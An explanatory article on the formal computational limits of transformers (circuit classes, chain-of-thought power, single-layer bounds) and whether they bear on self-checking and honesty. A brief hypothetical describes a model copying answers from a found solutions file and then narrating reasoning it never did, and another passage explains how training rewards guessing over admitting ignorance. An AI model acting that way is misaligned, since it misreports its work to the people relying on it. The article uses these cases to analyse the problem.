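# Do the formal limits of transformers constrain self-checking and honesty?

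## What would it mean for a formal limit to constrain checking or honesty?

Nearly all large language models are built on a kind of neural network called a transformer. Its design is defined by a few equations, so mathematicians can study what it can compute without running one, as they have long done for electronic circuits. They have proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute only a restricted class of functions each time it processes its input, and that this class grows if the model can write out intermediate steps and read them back.

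Those results matter in practice because people rely on models to check their own work, say how sure they are, and explain truthfully how they reached an answer. A model that can't compute an answer may also be unable to notice that its answer is wrong, but the second limit doesn't necessarily follow from the first. The inference can fail at several points, most of which concern definitions.

### How a transformer produces text

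A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It first turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) by adding one vector for the token itself to another for its position in the sequence. The vectors then pass through a series of layers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), in an outline for complexity theorists, divides the work of each layer into two steps. The first step, attention, moves information between positions. The layer computes a "query" from the vector at position i, and a "key" and a "value" from the vector at each position j. The score between the two positions is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in each. The softmax function converts the scores into attention weights that sum to one, and position i receives the weighted average of the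 values. The second step, called feed-forward, transforms each position's vector separately. Training sets the numbers that define all these operations, called the model's weights, and they then stay the same for every input.

A transformer's computation can be drawn as a grid with one column for each token and one row for each layer. Information moves up one row at a time and never down. At each row it can also move sideways over any distance, though in a model that generates text it moves only to the right, because each position attends to itself and earlier positions. A fact in the first column can therefore reach the last column in one step, but the longest chain of dependent layers equals the number of rows, whether the text has ten tokens or a hundred thousand.

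One run through the whole grid is a forward pass. At the top of the last column, the model produces a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one and appends it to the text, and the model runs again with one more column, a process called autoregressive generation. The new token is the only route by which a result from the top row can re-enter at the bottom. When a model uses such tokens for intermediate steps rather than for the answer, researchers call them a chain of thought.

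### Circuits and the classes they define

Theorists describe the power of this grid by comparing it with a Boolean circuit, a loop-free network of logic gates that turns input bits into an output bit. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem with inputs of every length needs a family of circuits, one for each length n. Theorists study how size and depth grow with n. "Polynomial size" means that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A transformer with a fixed number of layers, however long the text, resembles a circuit family of constant depth.

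Six classes of problem recur in this literature. Each contains the one before it.

| Class | What solves the problems in it | A familiar member |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, with AND, OR and NOT gates | Does a certain word occur in a text? |
| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1 | Multiplying two whole numbers; sorting a list |
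| NC1 | Circuits of polynomial size and logarithmic depth, with two inputs to a gate | A shell game: where is the ball after a list of shuffles of five cups? |
| Logarithmic space | A computer whose working memory grows only like the logarithm of the input | A treasure hunt in which each card names the next: does card 1 lead to the prize? |
| P | A computer whose running time grows like a polynomial | The determinant of a matrix, by Gaussian elimination |
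| NP | A polynomial-time check of a certificate for each yes-answer | Does a social network contain 300 people who are all friends with one another? |

Some of these need a word of explanation. The word search takes one AND gate for each place where the word might start and one OR gate over the lot, so its depth never grows. The shell game has a natural solution in logarithmic depth: combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so that a thousand shuffles take ten rounds. The treasure hunt needs memory only for the number of the current card and a count of steps. For the group of friends, which is Lance Fortnow's example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the certificate is the list of 300 names. Anyone can check it by looking up 44,850 pairs, whereas nobody knows a way of finding such groups that is much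 faster than trying them all. (Strictly, the NP problem lets the size of the group vary along with the network.)

Only the first step up this ladder, from AC0 to TC0, is proven to reach a larger class. No AC0 family can compute majority, which TC0 can. Nor can one compute parity, which is whether the number of 1s in a string is odd or even; *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (2026) gives a computer-checked version of that proof. The separations above TC0 are conjectures. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) lists as unknown whether TC0 contains all regular languages, the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise. The shell game is one such pattern. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that it is as hard as anything in NC1, so if TC0 could solve it, the two classes would be equal. Kolaitis and Sengupta note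 that nobody has even ruled out TC0 = P.

The standard theorem about a single forward pass places it inside TC0, under assumptions about numerical precision. Concluding that one pass cannot play the shell game at every length also requires the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ, a condition that careful authors state.

Even less is known without uniformity, the requirement that a single simple algorithm produce the circuit for every input length n. Without it, the circuits for different lengths can be unrelated. Fortnow suggests in Computational Complexity's *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (2025) that the weights of a trained network look a good deal like such a circuit, the product of a long offline search. He wrote that theorists could not rule out that TC0 without uniformity solves every problem in NEXP, a class of problems whose certificates may be exponentially long, though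 he would find it "incredibly surprising" if TC0 were that strong.

Most complexity theorists are very confident that the conjectures are true. In December 2026 P versus NP was still open, and Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96%. But a month earlier the field had lost one of its working assumptions, the exponential-time hypothesis, from which researchers had derived many other hardness results. The hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT (finding values that satisfy a certain kind of logical formula) takes time at least 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes the OpenAI proof that it is false. That news lowered Aaronson's confidence from 97% to 95%, and it rose a point in November, when AI systems proved VP ≠ VNP, an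 algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), that proof supplies no technique for separating the ordinary classes. None of this makes TC0 = NC1 likely, but it shows why the condition matters when the proved result is only that transformers cannot do this unless TC0 = NC1.

### Three reasons a model can fail

Suppose a model loses the shell game. There may be no setting of its weights that would let it win, which is a limit of expressivity, the subject of the theorems above. Such weights may exist but training did not find them, which is a problem of learnability. Or the model may have learned to compute the answer, but training rewarded it for giving a different output, which is a problem of incentives.

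A failure counts as a failure of expressivity only if no weights of that architecture, with that number of output tokens, could succeed. One set of weights failing is little evidence that others would fail, and a model that fails when it must answer at once may succeed when it has a thousand tokens to work through the problem first. Fortnow's remark about P versus NP illustrates how much such a claim requires. He notes that a proof that P ≠ NP would have to show, among much else, that "every possible set of weights" fails on the problem of the 300 friends.

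A single wrong answer is therefore never, by itself, a failure of expressivity, because for any question with a one-token answer, some set of weights outputs that token whatever the input. The test makes sense only for a task, meaning a range of inputs on which the same weights must do well.

A transformer can fail at a task because training didn't find the right weights, even when its architecture can express a solution. An experiment by Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, shows how to tell this failure of learnability from a limit on expressivity. They trained a one-layer transformer to track a state through a list of operations, writing out each intermediate state. When the operations were rotations of a six-step cycle, a model trained on short lists was nearly perfect on much longer ones. When they were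 arbitrary shuffles of five objects, the model broke down soon after the lists grew longer than those in its training. That result alone could suggest that the architecture can't handle long shuffles. But Huang and colleagues then trained the model on its own solutions, doubling the length at each stage, and after several stages it did about as well on shuffles as on rotations. Since the architecture and the style of working hadn't changed, suitable weights had existed from the start and the earlier training had failed to find them.

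Simple arithmetic is enough to show how incentives can discourage a model from admitting ignorance. If a training scheme gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Training therefore favours the guess, even when the model's internal state accurately marks it as a guess, and adding layers would not change this.

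### Being right, checking, calibration and honesty

Discussions of reliability tend to run four properties together. Correctness is agreement between the answer and the world. Self-verification is the model's judgement of whether an answer it produced is correct. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right, so that answers at 70% confidence turn out right 70% of the time; it belongs to a batch of answers and never to a single one. Honesty is agreement between what a model says and what it represents as true. (How anyone could establish what a model represents as true is a hard problem in its own right.)

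Each can fail while the other three hold. For example, a model could play a hundred rounds of the shell game, naming a cup and its confidence each round. Someone could then ask it to recheck its answers and explain how it got them.

- **Only correctness fails.** The model gives 70% confidence every time and is right in seventy rounds. On rechecking, it picks out the thirty misses, and it describes its working as it was. It was wrong thirty times, and nothing else is amiss.
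- **Only self-verification fails.** All hundred answers are right, at close to 100% confidence. On rechecking, the model slips while retracing the shuffles and rejects forty good answers, reporting in each case the conclusion it actually reached.
- **Only calibration fails.** All hundred answers are right and the recheck confirms every one, but the model had put each at 60%, and 60% was its real estimate.
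- **Only honesty fails.** Answers, confidences and rechecks are all in order. The model, however, copied the answers from a solutions file that it came across, represents that it did so, and describes tracing shuffles that it never traced.

A complexity theorem is not by itself a reason to expect dishonesty. The model in the last case was dishonest even though it had everything it needed to give a true account. Conversely, a model too weak for the shell game can output the wrong cup and still be honest, if it represents that cup as the right one.

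### From a theorem to a model

Is there a task that a transformer must fail no matter how its weights are set, even at the input and output lengths real models handle, and that involves checking its own answers, stating its uncertainty, or truthfully reporting what it believes and how it reasoned? And when trained models do fail at these things, is a formal limit the reason?

The phrase about length is there because the class theorems are asymptotic. They show that an architecture with a fixed number of layers eventually fails as n grows, but they usually don't give the n at which it fails. A real model has a context window, which caps the number of tokens it can take in. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 as an example. There are finitely many inputs below any such cap, so a circuit of constant depth could store the answer to each one, though it would be absurdly large. Membership in TC0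 or NC1 therefore puts no constraint on a finite list of inputs, and a particular model's limits must come from its actual size and depth.

The parity theorem shows how much a formal limit's practical effect can depend on the numbers. For all sufficiently large n, a circuit of fixed depth d that computes the parity of n bits needs a number of gates at least exponential in n^(1/(d−1)), up to a constant that depends on d. If we set that constant to 1 for illustration and n to 256,000, the bound at depth 3 is about 10^220 gates, far too many to build. At depth 100 it is about three gates, so the theorem still holds but rules out nothing of practical interest.

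The shell game is similar. Combining 256,000 shuffles in pairs takes 18 rounds. A reader of Fortnow's 2025 post asked why theorists assume constant depth when each new frontier model seems to have more layers than the last. The reply was that asymptotics are hard to match with real implementations, and that even a "shallow" network has hundreds of layers. If a few layers suffice for each round, such a network has enough depth for any shell game that fits in its context window, whether or not the conjecture holds. It would also need enough width and precision, and training would have to find the weights.

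A second gap lies between the worst case and the usual one. A problem falls outside a class as long as some inputs at each large length defeat the circuit, but those inputs may never come up in practice. Fortnow allows that P ≠ NP could be true while solvers and neural networks "work just fine on the problems we actually care about". Likewise, a proof that transformers with enough written steps can solve everything in P does not guarantee that the steps will fit into 256,000 tokens. To apply either kind of theorem to a particular model, someone has to work out the constants for its number of layers and precision, or run it on longer and longer inputs and see where it fails.

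## What can a transformer compute in a single pass?

Research on this question began with Michael Hahn's *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2020). Hahn studied parity and balanced brackets, where changing a single symbol can change the right answer. He showed that under softmax attention, changing one symbol in a text of length n shifts the model's final vector by an amount that shrinks like 1/n, because attention averages that symbol with all the others. Since flipping one bit always flips the parity, the model's outputs for odd and even strings draw together as the strings grow. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, point out that these limits seem to take hold only at unrealistic lengths, and that other researchers have found transformers that compute both functions reliably for all practical purposes.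 (Hahn's theorem doesn't forbid that: a small difference in output is still a difference, if the model's numbers are precise enough to record it.)

Later researchers set out to find the whole class of functions that one pass can compute.

### The TC0 bound and its proof

Everything a transformer computes in one forward pass lies in TC0 if its size and precision are limited as follows. As the input length n grows, the number of layers stays fixed, and so does the number of attention heads, which are copies of the attention step that run side by side within a layer. Each vector has at most polynomially many entries in n, and each number inside the model has at most c·log₂ n bits, for some constant c.

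William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a version of this result in 2023, and David Chiang tightened it in 2025. Kolaitis and Sengupta state it for encoders, transformers in which every position can attend to every other. The same proof covers decoders, the models that generate text, in which positions cannot attend to later ones.

The allowance of c·log₂ n bits is roughly what a model needs to represent a position's number or to spread its attention evenly over n positions. For n = 256,000 and c = 1, this is about 18 bits, close to the 16 or 32 that real models use.

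The proof replaces each part of the transformer with a circuit. Arithmetic on two numbers is easy to replace. Together the numbers have at most 2c·log₂ n bits, so they can take at most n^(2c) combinations of values, and a table of polynomial size can hold the answer for each combination. One level of AND gates selects the matching row, and one level of OR gates reads off the result. Circuits like this can compute multiplication, division and exponentials, and their depth stays constant as n grows.

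Sums need more than a lookup table, because attention adds n terms at once and a table of all their possible values would be exponentially large. Suppose the terms are whole numbers between 0 and n^c. (Fractions and negative numbers take some bookkeeping.) The circuit rewrites each term in unary, so that 5 becomes five 1s followed by 0s, and joins the strings end to end. It then counts the 1s by testing, for each k, whether there are at least k of them. Each test takes one threshold gate, which is a majority gate with some constant inputs added. The largest k that passes is the sum. The circuit still has polynomially many gates and constant depth.

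The circuit can now carry out a whole attention step. To get the score between positions i and j, it multiplies matching entries of the query and the key and adds the products. It looks up the exponential of each score, adds the exponentials, rounds the total to c·log₂ n bits, and divides each exponential by that total to get the attention weights. Then it multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds the results. It does this for all positions in parallel, so more positions require more gates but not more depth. The feed-forward step uses more products and sums, plus a lookup that replaces negative numbers with zero.

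If one layer takes t levels of gates, L layers take tL, which doesn't grow with n because L doesn't. The total can grow with n when the model writes out intermediate steps, because each new token starts another pass that builds on the one before.

For wide models the bound is nearly exact. A feed-forward step can compute a threshold gate: if s of the inputs are 1, then max(s − k + 1, 0) − max(s − k, 0) equals 1 when s is at least k, and 0 otherwise. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) uses a similar construction to show that networks with such steps are at least as powerful as threshold circuits. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, Li and colleagues proved in 2024 that transformers with logarithmic precision and polynomially wide vectors can compute every function in TC0. With suitable weights, a sufficiently wide model can therefore sort a list or multiply two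 long numbers in one pass. A model of fixed width may be able to compute much less.

### Hard attention and constant precision

Holding the number of bits constant as n grows is one of two changes to the assumptions that bring the class down to AC0, which has no majority gates. Spreading attention evenly over the text gives each position a weight of 1/n, which eventually rounds to zero, so the model can no longer count across the whole text.

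The other change is unique hard attention, in which each position copies the value from the one position with the highest score. This lowers the bound to AC0 at any precision, because attention no longer adds anything up. Position j is chosen if its score beats that of position 1, position 2, and so on, and AND gates can combine these comparisons. Two vectors from the layer below determine each new vector, so if there are polynomially many possible vectors at the start, there are still polynomially many after a constant number of layers, however many digits each contains. Such transformers can't compute everything in AC0, as Barceló and colleagues showed in 2024. If a position instead averages over all the positions that tie for the highest score, the transformer can count again, and with logarithmic precision the bound is again TC0.

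Real models use softmax attention and a fixed number format, so strictly speaking the AC0 theorem applies to them. But parity lies outside AC0, and transformers can compute it at practical lengths. A 16-bit format also has nearly as many bits as log₂ n, which is 18 for an input of about 262,000 tokens. Logarithmic precision is therefore a better assumption for real models at the lengths they handle, even though their precision doesn't grow with input length.

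### Five cups

The standard example of a task that seems to be beyond one pass is a version of the shell game. Someone rearranges five cups n times, each time by one of the 120 possible permutations, and the task is to work out where each cup ends up. Mathematicians call this the word problem of S5, the group of permutations of five objects. It is complete for NC1, which means that it belongs to NC1 and that a very simple circuit can translate any other problem in NC1 into it. One pass therefore can't solve it for every n unless TC0 = NC1.

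Barrington's proof shows that shuffling cups can be as hard as evaluating logical formulas, by using shuffles to compute logic. Let a be the shuffle that moves the cup in place 1 to place 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 1. Let b move 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2 and 2 to 1. To compute "x AND y" for two bits x and y, we write down four shuffles in a row: a, b, the reverse of a, and the reverse of b. We leave out a and its reverse if x is 0, and b and its reverse if y is 0. If either bit is 0, the remaining shuffles cancel and every cup returns to its original place. If both are 1, the four shuffles together send 1 to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 4 and 4 to 1, so every cup moves. The final positions of the cups therefore give the value of "x AND y".

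The combined shuffle is again a single cycle through all five places, so the block of four can replace the shuffle a in a larger block, with the places relabelled, and this nesting can be repeated. NOT takes one extra shuffle at the end, and OR can be built from AND and NOT. Each level of nesting makes the list four times as long, so a formula with log₂ n levels becomes a list of n² shuffles, which is polynomial. The construction fails with four or fewer cups because deeply nested blocks cancel out regardless of the bits. Tracking that few cups is a TC0 problem.

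Evaluating a logical formula such as "(x AND NOT y) OR (y AND z)", when the formula is part of the input, is also complete for NC1, so one pass cannot do it for formulas of every length unless TC0 = NC1.

### Reachability and circuits

Graph reachability is probably harder. The input is a list of one-way links between points, and the question is whether some chain of links leads from one given point to another. It resembles the treasure hunt, except that a card may name several next cards, so the solver has to find the right route as well as follow it. Peng and colleagues call the problem derivability because much reasoning has this form, with partial conclusions as the points and legal single steps as the links.

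Their argument bounds the memory needed to simulate a transformer, whereas the TC0 theorem uses circuits. A program can simulate one layer with a few nested loops over positions and vector entries, storing only the loop counters and a partial result, which take some multiple of log n bits. To simulate the next layer, it recomputes each value from the layer below when needed instead of storing them all. Each layer multiplies the running time but adds only a few counters, so one pass fits in logarithmic space, or L. Reachability is complete for NL, the version of logarithmic space in which the machine may guess, so one pass can't solve it at every length unless L = NL. One pass also can't evaluate circuits in which many gates can share an intermediate result, or solve Horn satisfiability, which covers rules of the form "if A and B, then C", at every length unless L = P.

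These tasks are safer examples than the cups because they need a weaker assumption. Circuit evaluation is out of reach if TC0 is smaller than P, while the argument about the cups needs TC0 to be smaller than NC1. Because NC1 lies between TC0 and P, anyone who accepts the assumption about the cups must also accept the one about circuit evaluation, but TC0 could equal NC1 and still be smaller than P.

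A general problem can be hard even when a special case of it is easy. Multiplying long numbers amounts to evaluating one particular arithmetic circuit, and it lies in TC0, so the difficulty of evaluating circuits in general can't explain why language models do badly at it. Peng and colleagues think their theorem about circuits in general goes a long way towards explaining failures at such tasks, but training is a more likely cause.

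It is unclear how soon someone might remove the condition. Superpolynomial lower bounds for general TC0 remain a central open problem, according to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*. This year's AI proofs have not obviously brought them closer. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on Fortnow's website, lists 40 families of results in theoretical computer science as of October 7. One derandomises logarithmic space exactly, but no title on the list mentions a separation of TC0 from NC1.

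Some limits are unconditional, but they concern problems so hard that nobody expected a single pass to solve them. Logarithmic space is provably smaller than polynomial space, so a transformer that uses the same weights for boards of every size can't always tell in one pass who wins from a given position in the board game Hex.

### Composing two functions in one layer

Communication complexity gives explicit numerical limits that don't depend on any unproven conjecture. It studies how many bits people holding different parts of an input must exchange to compute something, even if each person has unlimited computing power.

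Peng and colleagues studied questions such as "What is the profession of John's mother?" The prompt lists the mothers of n people, then the professions of n possible mothers, and then asks the question. They proved that a single attention layer can't answer all such questions correctly if H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n, where H is the number of heads, d is the length of the vector that each head outputs, and p is the number of bits in each number.

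To see why, suppose that Grace has the list of mothers, Faye has the list of professions and Xavier has the question. All three know that the question is about John. At John's token, each head outputs a weighted sum of value vectors divided by the sum of the weights. Both sums split into parts from Faye's, Grace's and Xavier's tokens. So Xavier can compute the layer's exact output if Faye sends him, for each of the H heads, d numbers for her part of the numerator and one for her part of the denominator. This is a total of H(d + 1)p bits, at p bits per number. Grace may send as much as she likes.

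But Faye doesn't know who John's mother is, so her message has to work for every possible mother. With n professions to choose from, there are n^n possible lists, and it takes n log₂ n bits to tell them apart. If Faye sends fewer bits, two lists must produce the same message. Those lists give different professions for at least one woman. If she is John's mother, Xavier gives the same answer in both cases and is wrong in one of them.

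A single layer could easily look up Helen's profession if the query token were "Helen". But the query token is "John", so the layer has to compress all the professions into a few sums before anything has identified Helen as the relevant person. A second layer solves this problem, because the first can find Helen and the second can look up her profession.

How long a prompt must be before the theorem applies depends on what d means. Peng and colleagues' theorem statement calls it the embedding dimension, the length of the full vector at each position. In their definitions and proof, it is the output dimension of one head, which is usually much smaller. GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, had 96 heads in each layer, each with an output of 128 numbers. At 16 bits a number, Faye's message is 96 × 129 × 16 = 198,144 bits long, and n log₂ n first exceeds that at n = 14,350. (If d were GPT-3's full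 embedding dimension of 12,288, the threshold would be about 950,500.) If it takes roughly a dozen tokens to state one mother and one profession, 14,350 of each take about 170,000 tokens. That is too long for GPT-3's context window, but many current models have windows large enough to hold it.

Just past the threshold, though, the guaranteed error rate is tiny. If Faye's message is R bits too short, the layer errs with probability at least R/(3n log₂ n) over random lists and questions. At n = 14,350 the message is 12 bits too short, which guarantees an error rate of about one in 50,000 questions. At twice that n the guaranteed rate is 18%, but the prompt would be about 340,000 tokens long. The guaranteed rate never exceeds one third. The formula assumes that the professions are random. If every woman on the list were a doctor, Faye would have almost nothing to send.

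A real attention layer probably fails much sooner than the proof guarantees, because the proof lets the participants use the best possible encoding, while the layer can send only a certain kind of weighted average. Peng and colleagues complain that lower bounds in general often vastly overestimate what the devices they are meant to limit can do.

### More than one layer

Real models have dozens of layers, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their composition bound does not hold for two layers. Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved a version for any fixed number of layers in *Theoretical Limitations of Multi-Layer Transformer* (2024). They showed that a decoder with L layers can compose L functions in sequence only if its width grows at least as fast as some power of n. With L + 1 layers, a far smaller width is enough. The proof does not rely on any unproven conjecture.

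The theorem does assume that positions attend only backwards. A similar theorem for encoders would imply new lower bounds for a type of constant-depth circuit on which the usual techniques don't work, so Kolaitis and Sengupta say it would be a technical breakthrough. The hard task also gets longer as the model gets deeper. For a model with 96 layers, the theorem concerns a chain of 96 functions, so it gives no reason to expect trouble with a question about John's mother or a chain of ten.

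### Outputs that no prompt can elicit

Counting also limits what a transformer can output. If the software always picks the most likely next token, each prompt leads to exactly one output. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^10 ten-token prompts, so they can produce at most that many outputs. But there are 50,000^20 possible twenty-token texts. Ten-token prompts can therefore produce at most one in 10^47 of those texts, and each additional output token divides that maximum share by 50,000.

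*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger version, in which the prompt consists of m freely chosen vectors that need not correspond to any words. It assumes that every entry of these vectors lies within r of zero and that the model can't distinguish values inside the same interval of width ε. If each vector has d entries, there are at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) distinguishable prompts. A text is accessible if some prompt elicits it. The limit on prompts implies that every text of a given length can be accessible only up to a length at most proportional to m. Beyond that length, the accessible share falls exponentially. Sampling doesn't help much, because if the model can't produce a text by always taking the most likely token, no random method of choosing tokens will produce it more than half the time.

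To test this, Meyer and colleagues froze the weights of small open models and tried to make each model reproduce a target text exactly by adjusting up to five prompt vectors. The success rate stayed high up to a certain text length and then collapsed. That length grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of vectors. The models could reproduce longer passages from books than sequences of random tokens, presumably because book passages contain less information per token. After refinements for the shape of each model's vector space, the theoretical ceiling on the growth rate was about 5 to 11 times the measured rate, which is unusually close for a theorem about transformers.

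The paper's broader claim, that most sequences stay out of reach however long the prompt, has weaker support. It requires assuming that a model can't distinguish two prompts whose vectors have nearly the same overall distribution, which Meyer and colleagues concede is not a trivial assumption. The resulting threshold is also more than 10^400 tokens for a model with 896 entries per vector, the width of the smallest Qwen-2.5 model they tested, even if each entry could take only three distinguishable values.

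They also trained models to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens. Accuracy dropped abruptly at some greater length, which they take as a sign of the predicted limit. But that limit has a threshold of 10^400 tokens, so it can't be what stops a model from copying a few hundred. Since the models had never trained on anything longer than 50 tokens, a failure to learn how to copy longer strings explains the drop better.

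The counting argument also doesn't directly limit self-checking or honesty. Nearly all the texts that a short prompt can't elicit are long runs of random tokens. Answers such as "yes", "no" and "70% sure" are far shorter than the length at which the argument starts to apply.

### One finite model

The proof of the TC0 theorem turns one pass of a particular 96-layer model into a threshold circuit more than a thousand levels deep. To prove that the model must lose track of the cups after 10,000 shuffles, whatever its weights, it would be enough to show that no circuit of that depth and size can track them. Nobody knows how to prove a limit like that. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* notes that strong lower bounds are missing even for threshold circuits of depth three. Assuming that TC0 ≠ NC1 wouldn't help, because the conjecture doesn't give the number of shuffles at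 which failure begins.

The bounds that give specific numbers apply only to a single layer or to the variety of texts that short prompts can elicit. For a whole model on inputs that fit in its context window, researchers have to measure the length at which it fails the cups task in a single pass.

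## How much does writing out steps add?

Each token that a model writes and reads back carries a result from the top layer to the bottom, so the number of serial steps grows with the number of tokens. A 96-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can carry out about 96,000 layer computations, each depending on the one before. But a token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries less than 16 bits, so little information passes from the top of one pass to the bottom of the next.

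A transformer can get beyond TC0 only if the number of tokens it writes grows with the input. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that any procedure that runs a transformer a constant number of times is still a constant-depth circuit. For example, ten passes through a 96-layer model have a fixed depth, just as one pass through a 960-layer model does.

### The cups, one shuffle at a time

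Sixteen bits are more than enough to record the state of the shell game, because five cups have only 120 arrangements. Suppose the cups start in the order ABCDE and go through the four shuffles from Barrington's construction, which are a, b, the reverse of a, and the reverse of b. A model that writes down the arrangement after each shuffle produces EABCD, ACEDB, CEDBA and DCAEB. Each entry depends only on the previous entry and the next shuffle. There are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible combinations of the two, so a feed-forward step can store the answer for every one. Tracking 40,000 shuffles instead of four takes more passes, but the computation in each pass is no harder.

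The model also has to find the right shuffle. After writing k arrangements, it must fetch shuffle k + 1, and the same weights must do this for every k and every length of list. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) solve this in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* with a layer-norm hash. Attention can count by averaging, but averages taken at different positions have different denominators, so equal counts give different averages. The hash turns a number x into the vector (x, 1, −x, −1), scaled to length one. Dividing all four entries by the same positive number leaves the scaled vector unchanged, so the different denominators no longer matter. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 only if their numbers are equal, so the attention score is highest at the right position. The same construction can simulate any machine with a fixed number of internal states, using n + 1 tokens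 for an input of length n.

He and colleagues trained small transformers, most with four layers, on a version of the game that uses only 60 of the 120 permutations. Models that wrote out the arrangement after each shuffle solved lists of every length tested, from 8 shuffles to 128. Models trained to write fewer entries than there were shuffles failed. Models trained to answer at once did well on short lists, but their accuracy dropped sharply beyond a certain length, which was greater for models with more layers.

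The researchers also erased the successful models' written steps before the models answered, and accuracy fell to chance. But accuracy also fell to chance on easier versions of the game, where one pass could in principle beat guessing, so the drop partly reflects what the models had learned to rely on and is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks. For the version with 60 permutations, however, a 2013 result by Miles and Viola implies that, unless TC0 = NC1, one pass can hardly beat guessing on long random lists, so the difficulty is not confined to a few rare inputs.

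### How power grows with the number of tokens

The table assumes logarithmic precision and a fixed number of layers.

| Tokens written for an input of length n | What the model can compute |
|---|---|
| A constant number | Only problems in TC0 |
| A multiple of log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| A multiple of n | Everything a Turing machine can do in linear time, including all regular languages, but nothing that needs much more than n² time or more than linear memory |
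| Polynomial in n | Exactly P |
| No limit | Everything that any computer can compute |

Merrill and Sabharwal showed that chains of logarithmic length stay within logarithmic space. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, lowered the bound to TC0, or to AC0 at constant precision. Chains this short add little because so few are possible. With a vocabulary of two tokens, there are 2^(c·log₂ n) = n^c chains of length c·log₂ n, and a larger vocabulary only raises the exponent. A polynomial-size circuit can therefore check every token of every chain in parallel, testing whether it is the one the model would write after the tokens before it. Exactly one chain passes, and the circuit outputs that chain's final answer.

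The upper limits for longer chains come from simulating the transformer on an ordinary machine. If the input has n tokens and the chain has t, the simulation takes about n + t passes, and each pass attends to up to n + t positions. The total work is about (n + t)², apart from logarithmic factors. If t is polynomial in n, the total work is too, so a transformer with a polynomial-length chain can only solve problems in P.

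Li, Liu and colleagues also proved that a transformer can evaluate any circuit with T gates by writing T tokens, one per gate, even at constant precision. For each gate, the model attends to the earlier tokens that hold the gate's inputs, computes the output, and writes it as the next token. But this construction stores the circuit's wiring in the vectors that mark each position, so a circuit with more gates needs a model with more parameters.

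If TC0 turned out to equal P, even a chain of polynomial length would not take a model outside TC0. At constant precision, the gain from a long chain doesn't depend on any conjecture. A single pass stays within AC0, which contains neither parity nor the cup problem, and a chain of linear length solves both.

With no limit on tokens, a model also needs a way to stop. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that the usual definition fixes the number of tokens in advance, but simulating an arbitrary program requires a special token that ends the run whenever it appears.

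### How a transformer runs a Turing machine

Merrill and Sabharwal showed that polynomial chains cover all of P by making a transformer imitate a Turing machine. This is a simple theoretical computer with a finite set of states, a tape divided into cells, and a head that sits over one cell at a time. At each step, a fixed table specifies the next state, the symbol to write and the direction to move, based on the current state and the symbol under the head. A Turing machine can solve in polynomial time any problem that an ordinary computer can.

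Each token in the chain records the new state, the symbol written and the move for one step. No token holds the tape itself, so the model has to compute which symbol is under the head before every step.

1. It adds up all the moves so far to get the head's position.
2. It finds the most recent earlier step at which the head was in that position.
3. It retrieves the symbol written there. If the head has never been there, the symbol comes from the input, or the cell is blank.
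4. It looks up the state and symbol in the table and writes the next token.

Suppose the head starts at cell 0, writes 1 and moves right, writes 0 and moves right, then writes 1 and moves left. The moves add up to +1, so the head is now over cell 1. It last visited that cell at the second step, when it wrote 0, so the model reads 0.

A run of t steps takes t tokens, plus one for each symbol of output. The weights don't change with the length of the input, but the construction differs from real models in several ways. It uses hard attention that averages over ties, its precision grows with length, a position can't attend to itself, and each layer can normalise a selected part of a vector instead of the whole.

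### What the steps cost

A Turing machine is slow because its head has to move one cell at a time, while an ordinary program can jump to any memory address. A program that takes t steps can take about t² steps on a Turing machine, so a chain of thought that writes out each of the machine's steps can take about t² tokens. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) describes chains that avoid most of this slowdown by recording each change to memory as an address and a new value. A program without multiplication or division then takes about t·log t tokens.

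The difference can determine whether a chain fits in a model's context window. Take Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find shortest routes, on a map with 1,000 junctions and 5,000 roads. It takes about 15,000 steps, and its memory addresses are about 15 bits long. If all the constants are 1, the direct method takes about 225,000 tokens and the Turing machine about 225 million. Only the shorter chain would fit in a window of 256,000 tokens. To get the shorter chain, Li, Svete and colleagues had to change the model by using vectors that lengthen slowly with the input, a chain of vectors instead of tokens, or an extra layer of a different kind.

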